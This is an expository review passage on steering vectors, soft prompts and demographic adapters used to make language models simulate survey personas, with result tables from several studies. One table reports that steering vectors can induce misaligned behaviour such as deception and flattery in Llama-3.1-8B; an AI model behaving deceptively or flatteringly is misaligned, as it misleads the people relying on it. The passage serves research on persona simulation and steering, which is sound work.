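Most of the fine-tuned models above still take the name of a group or person as part of the prompt. A researcher can instead specify the persona with numbers, which a program adds to the model's internal calculations while the model generates text. If these numbers completely replace the persona text, the prompt has no persona wording to vary.

Much of the research on this technique measures how strongly a model expresses a trait such as extraversion, rather than whether it answers as extraverted people do. A model that exaggerated extraversion in every reply would score very high on the trait but resemble hardly any real people.

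### How a steering vector works

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, known as the token's hidden state. In the smaller open models the list has a few thousand entries. A steering vector is a list of the same length that moves hidden states in a chosen direction. Researchers usually calculate one as the difference between a model's average hidden states under two contrasting conditions, a method in use since about 2023. *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, built an automated recipe for character traits on this method. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, follow that recipe in these steps:

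1. A language model writes five pairs of instructions, one of each pair encouraging a trait and the other discouraging it, and 20 questions likely to bring the trait out.
2. The model to be steered answers every question under every instruction, which gives 200 replies. A program records the hidden states and averages them separately for the two kinds of instruction.
3. Subtracting the "discouraging" average from the "encouraging" one gives the steering vector v.
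4. When the model later answers a new question, the program replaces the hidden state h at one chosen layer with h + αv. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α suppresses the trait.

Suppose hidden states had only three entries, averaging (2, 5, 1) under outgoing instructions and (2, 1, 3) under reserved ones. Then v is the difference, (0, 4, −2). With α at 0.5, adding αv changes a hidden state of (1, 2, 2) to (1, 4, 1), which the remaining layers then process.

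Researchers can use learned control signals only with access to the model's weights or to a service that exposes its hidden states. This excludes most commercial models. The open models in the studies below mostly have 7 to 24 billion parameters. A vector made for one model generally doesn't work in another, because the entries in the two models' hidden states have different meanings.

### Adding and subtracting traits

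Feng and colleagues made vectors for both ends of the five standard personality dimensions. GPT-4.1-mini then rated the steered replies from 0 to 100 on how strongly they expressed each trait.

| Trait | α = −1 | α = 0 (no steering) | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23 | 45 | 85 | 98 |
| Nervous | 7 | 13 | 46 | 97 |
| Dependable | 69 | 94 | 94 | 93 |
| Self-interested | 5 | 8 | 13 | 21 |

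The first two traits respond as intended. The model already seemed so dependable that steering added nothing, and it stayed unselfish even under strong steering, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training. Any simulated population needs some selfish people, who would be hard to produce with this vector. Reusens and colleagues had found a similar difficulty with unflattering traits in persona prompts.

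The vectors can also be combined. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. But the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" point in partly the same direction, so steering toward one trait may also produce some of the other. People's traits are linked too, but trait scores can't show whether the links in the model have the right strength.

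On PersonalityBench, an independent set of situational questions, steering averaged 9.60 and fine-tuning 9.61, only slightly above the 9.43 for a prompt containing a model-written description of the trait. A prompt with a single adjective scored 8.39. The benchmark gives higher scores for stronger expression of a trait, and nobody compared the answers with those of real extraverts or neurotics. The similar scores for steering and fine-tuning therefore give no reason to think that steering would match models fine-tuned on survey answers.

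For most traits, personality scores rose almost linearly as α increased, which could be useful for simulation. A researcher with human personality scores could in principle give each simulated person a different α, so that the population had the right mix of shy and outgoing people. To test the match with humans, the researcher would still have to check whether the steered personas answer other questions as such people do.

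### Fifty behaviours

Personality may be especially easy to steer. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering against prompts of the form "You are" on 50 behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4.1 scored the replies on how well they showed the intended behaviour.

| Kind of behaviour | Examples | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion, neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
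| Misaligned behaviour | Deception, flattery | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | Vegan, pirate, religious person | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The fifth category, style and formatting, gave very mixed results. The paper also describes fine-tuning as a third method but reports no scores for it.

Bas and Novak attribute the pattern to the difference between dispositions and knowledge. A vector can make everything a model writes sound more anxious, but playing Marie Curie requires facts about her life, which the vector doesn't supply. Most survey personas probably resemble the vegan and the religious person more than extraversion, because answering as a member of a group depends on knowing what its members tend to think. If so, steering alone would be a poor substitute for a persona prompt. However, the evidence comes from only one small model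 and one layer, and Bas and Novak warn that GPT-4.1 may have scored caricatures highly.

### Strength and fluency

In the same study, trait scores rose with α, peaked at low to moderate strength and then fell. Relevance to the question and coherence fell throughout. Steered replies averaged 44 out of 100 for relevance and 49 for coherence, while prompted replies averaged about 80 and 88. These averages cover all trials, so steering strengths that nobody would use in practice may have lowered them.

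There was no easy way to predict which vectors would work. Across the 50 behaviours, the degree of difference between the two sets of examples had almost no correlation with the steered model's trait scores (−0.05). Using more examples allowed stronger steering before quality collapsed. Researchers have to choose α by trying several values, and the value that gives the highest trait score may not best match human answers.

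Ordinary benchmarks can miss the damage from steering. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered two models toward six traits, including humour, passion and malice. For all but one trait, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths that badly degraded the models' prose. Survey items are multiple-choice too, so strong steering might damage survey answers less than essays. But if it did damage them, a researcher couldn't tell from the chosen letters alone. Feng and colleagues also report almost unchanged MMLU scores, but their system chose strengths close to zero on that test, so it hardly steered the model.

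Izawa and colleagues suspected that the damage came from adding the vector to the whole hidden state, which carries facts and grammar as well as style. They traced the traits to attention heads, the units that bring information from earlier tokens into the current one. In each model, three of the about 30 heads in a single layer contributed most to all six traits.

Steering only those three heads usually did much less harm. For humour in Qwen2.5-7B, it could reach an average trait score of 61 with coherence of at least 80 out of 100, compared with 18 for the usual method. Steering the three heads gave the best trade-off between trait score and coherence in 11 of 12 comparisons for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama-3.1-8B. In two larger models, the relevant heads were spread over several layers.

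Switching off the most influential heads in three layers also greatly weakened personas set by ordinary prompts, but the text stayed coherent. Prompts and vectors therefore seem to work partly through the same components. Izawa and colleagues, like Feng and colleagues and Bas and Novak, tested only how strongly a trait is expressed. An exaggerated persona may become more fluent without getting any closer to a real respondent.

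### Demographic vectors and the World Values Survey

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation*, compared steered answers with people's answers. They note that hidden states for different personas spread out in a model's middle layers and bunch together again in the upper ones. Their method, PSII, adds demographic vectors to these hidden states to keep the personas apart.

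PSII covers 13 attributes, such as sex, education, religion and social class. GPT-4o writes 40 survey questions for each attribute. For each value of an attribute, such as "low income", it also writes five instructions to be that kind of person. The model to be steered answers the questions under each instruction. The vector for low income is that model's average hidden state under the low-income instructions minus its average over all income levels.

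When a simulated respondent answers the survey, the program adds a vector for each attribute, most of them at different layers. It also does three other things:

- It keeps an ordinary persona prompt with about 30 details, including age and country.
- It adds random noise to the hidden states, so that people with the same demographics don't all answer alike.
- It translates the prompt into one of five languages, chosen at random, and adds a vector trained on text in that language.

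The test used 259 World Values Survey questions and the profiles of 100 randomly chosen respondents. The table shows the KL divergence from the human answers (lower is better) for PSII, three alternatives, and PSII with one part removed.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | 1.22 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Written life stories (SimVBG) | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
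| Persona vectors, adapted to demographics | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| PSII | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| PSII without demographic vectors | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| PSII without noise | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| PSII without the persona prompt | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

PSII reduced the divergence by 34% to 60% compared with the persona prompt, and by 15% to 36% compared with the life stories. It also came much closer to the human spread of answers. Wang and colleagues measure spread by entropy, from 0 for unanimity to 1 for an even split. The gap from the human figure was 0.38 to 0.54 with persona prompts and 0.004 to 0.21 with PSII. (A small gap doesn't mean that the right answers are popular, since 80/20 and 20/80 splits have the same entropy.)

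Persona vectors alone did not produce this gain. When adapted to demographics, they did worse than the persona prompt in three of the four models and barely better in the fourth. Without noise, PSII lost between a third and a half of its advantage over the persona prompt, and in three models it did worse than the life stories.

The noise in PSII's formula contains no information about the person and changes with every token, so it doesn't give a simulated person lasting views. Bang and colleagues had shown that such randomness can make survey results look realistic while each persona contradicts itself from one interview to the next. Wang and colleagues report neither test-retest reliability nor correlations between answers, so PSII may have the same problem. Choosing the language at random also adds variety unrelated to the person, since a respondent from Chile may answer in Russian.

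Wang and colleagues also used human answers to choose where to insert the vectors. For Qwen2.5-7B, they tried each attribute at all 28 layers and kept the layer that brought the model's answers closest to people's. They don't mention reserving separate questions for this choice. Two random assignments of attributes to layers did about as badly as the persona prompt, with divergences of 1.05 and 1.41 instead of 0.48. In the other three models, they inserted the vectors at the same relative depth and PSII still did best, which is reassuring. But all four models answered the same survey, so someone with a new questionnaire and no human answers couldn't know whether these layers were still the right ones.

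The largest gap in the evidence is that Wang and colleagues don't show whether the vector for a group, such as women, makes answers more like that group's. They compared the combined answers of all 100 simulated respondents with the human distribution. The overall score might have been nearly as good if the program had given every respondent vectors meant for a different one. Running that control would be the simplest way to find out what the vectors contribute.

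### Whether the vectors inherit the prompts' faults

The PSII vectors come from prompts, so they could carry the prompts' stereotypes into the hidden states. GPT-4o is asked to write instructions that tell the model to adopt the "typical attitudes" of a group. The request's example of a low-income person is Alex, who works two minimum-wage jobs and distrusts large corporations. The 40 questions are meant to bring out a category's concerns and "potential biases". Subtracting the average over all income levels then leaves what distinguishes characters like Alex from the rest, a kind of difference that models often exaggerate.

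Wang and colleagues removed explicit stereotypes and offensive descriptions by hand. That wouldn't remove milder assumptions, such as that poor people distrust corporations, and it can't correct the size of a difference between groups. Only comparing the model's answers with human answers for each group could show how serious the problem is.

The evidence on wording is better but incomplete. Each vector averages 200 replies to five different instructions, so no single phrase should matter much. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the vectors with different random seeds or with GPT-5-mini as the writer, the divergence stayed between 0.48 and 0.52. They also reworded the request to GPT-4o in four ways, but checked only that the resulting descriptions were similar in meaning. The rewording experiments showed that similar descriptions can still produce different answers. PSII also keeps a long persona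 prompt, which the researchers didn't reword.

### Soft prompts and modules trained on answers

A researcher can avoid model-written descriptions by learning the control signal from human answers. A soft prompt replaces the words of the persona with a short series of vectors, placed before the question in the same form as the model's token embeddings. Twenty vectors of 4,096 entries each contain 81,920 numbers. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them to fit a group's real answers, as in fine-tuning, but the model's weights stay fixed.

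A learned group embedding has one vector for each group, and a user embedding has one for each person, trained on that person's earlier answers. The language vectors in PSII are trained similarly, but to predict ordinary text instead of survey answers. These signals have no wording to vary, but a person can't read them to check what they mean. Unlike a persona prompt, they also can't represent a new group until somebody has collected answers from it.

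*Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation*, by Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), partly solves the problem of new groups. Their system, PARADE, trains a separate low-rank adapter for each demographic value, such as "female" or "aged 60 or over", and adds up the adapters that fit a respondent. The adapters change the model's weights, so this is a form of fine-tuning, but the choice of adapters sets the persona and the prompt contains only the question. With two sexes, six age groups and 50 countries, 58 demographic adapters cover all 600 combinations, including ones missing from the training data.

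Adding adapters for separate traits assumes that each trait shifts the log odds of an answer by a fixed amount. If being a woman raises the log odds of supporting a policy by 0.3 and being over 60 lowers them by 0.5, the log odds for a woman over 60 fall by 0.2. The sum will be wrong if women over 60 have a reason to support the policy that younger women and older men don't have. PARADE trains a respondent's adapters together and learns a weight for each attribute, which may reduce such errors.

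The table gives World Values Survey results for two models. The distance is the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human distribution.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: individual answers matched | Distance | Qwen3.5-9B: individual answers matched | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | 37.4% | 0.361 | 40.3% | 0.336 |
| Written life stories (SimVBG) | 41.9% | 0.281 | 43.4% | 0.224 |
| One ordinary adapter | 48.1% | 0.334 | 46.8% | 0.365 |
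| PARADE | 48.4% | 0.181 | 48.9% | 0.195 |

Training on human answers brought most of the improvement in matching individuals, and PARADE added little to what one ordinary adapter achieved. PARADE's main advantage is a far more realistic distribution of answers, though some of that may have nothing to do with demographics. Before training the demographic adapters, Cao and colleagues train a shared one on randomly chosen answers, so that the model learns the survey format without learning to prefer any option. This training also teaches the model to spread its probabilities evenly, which would counteract the overconfidence seen throughout these studies. On a second benchmark, SocioBench, the life stories came closer than PARADE to the human distribution with Ministral-3-8B.

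### Group differences inside the model

Control signals would be most useful if models already contained accurate information about groups but prompts failed to bring it out. Some evidence suggests they do. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang found, across 22 demographic groups, that opinions read from a model's internal states were 52% to 66% closer to the human distributions than the model's own answers. This method was competitive with fine-tuning and used nearly 300 times less computation. Changing features of particular attention heads also moved the model's answers closer to a group's or further from them.

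Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, tested whether a model also represents the differences between groups correctly, using Pew data on 169 combinations of two traits, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats under 30. For each pair of groups, Robbani compared the distance between their real answers with the distance between their hidden states in Mistral-7B. At the best attention heads, the two sets of distances correlated at up to about 0.63. The correlation was weakest for combinations of race and religion, where it depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

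Little of this affected the model's answers. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt changed the model's predictions by less than 2% of their error, or 3.9% in the instruction-tuned version. The study then trained a linear predictor on hidden states to estimate each group's answers. For combinations of age and party, the predictor's estimates had a Wasserstein distance of 0.211 from the real answers, compared with 0.300 for the model's own answers. The average of other groups' real answers to the same question was closer still, at 0.133, even though it used no information about the group.

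The model's internal representation of the groups was fairly accurate over hundreds of questions but almost useless for any single question. The linear predictor was no better than the model's own answers at predicting which groups would agree more with a statement. Within single questions, its ranking of the groups had a correlation of −0.05 to 0.07 with the real ranking, compared with 0.06 to 0.11 for the model's own answers. Even with the survey's sampling error, a correlation above 0.8 was possible.

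Robbani also replaced one group's activations with another's to see whether the answers would move toward the second group's. For race combined with political ideology, replacing the output of all 32 heads in one layer moved the answers in the right direction, by 42% as much as changing the identity in the prompt, which itself had a small effect. For race combined with religion, replacing only the head that best reflected group differences overall moved the answers slightly in the wrong direction on average, and did worse than replacing randomly chosen heads in all 12 pairs of groups. These experiments cover only one 7-billion-parameter model, but they are a strong reason to check the direction of any steering effect against human answers before relying on it.
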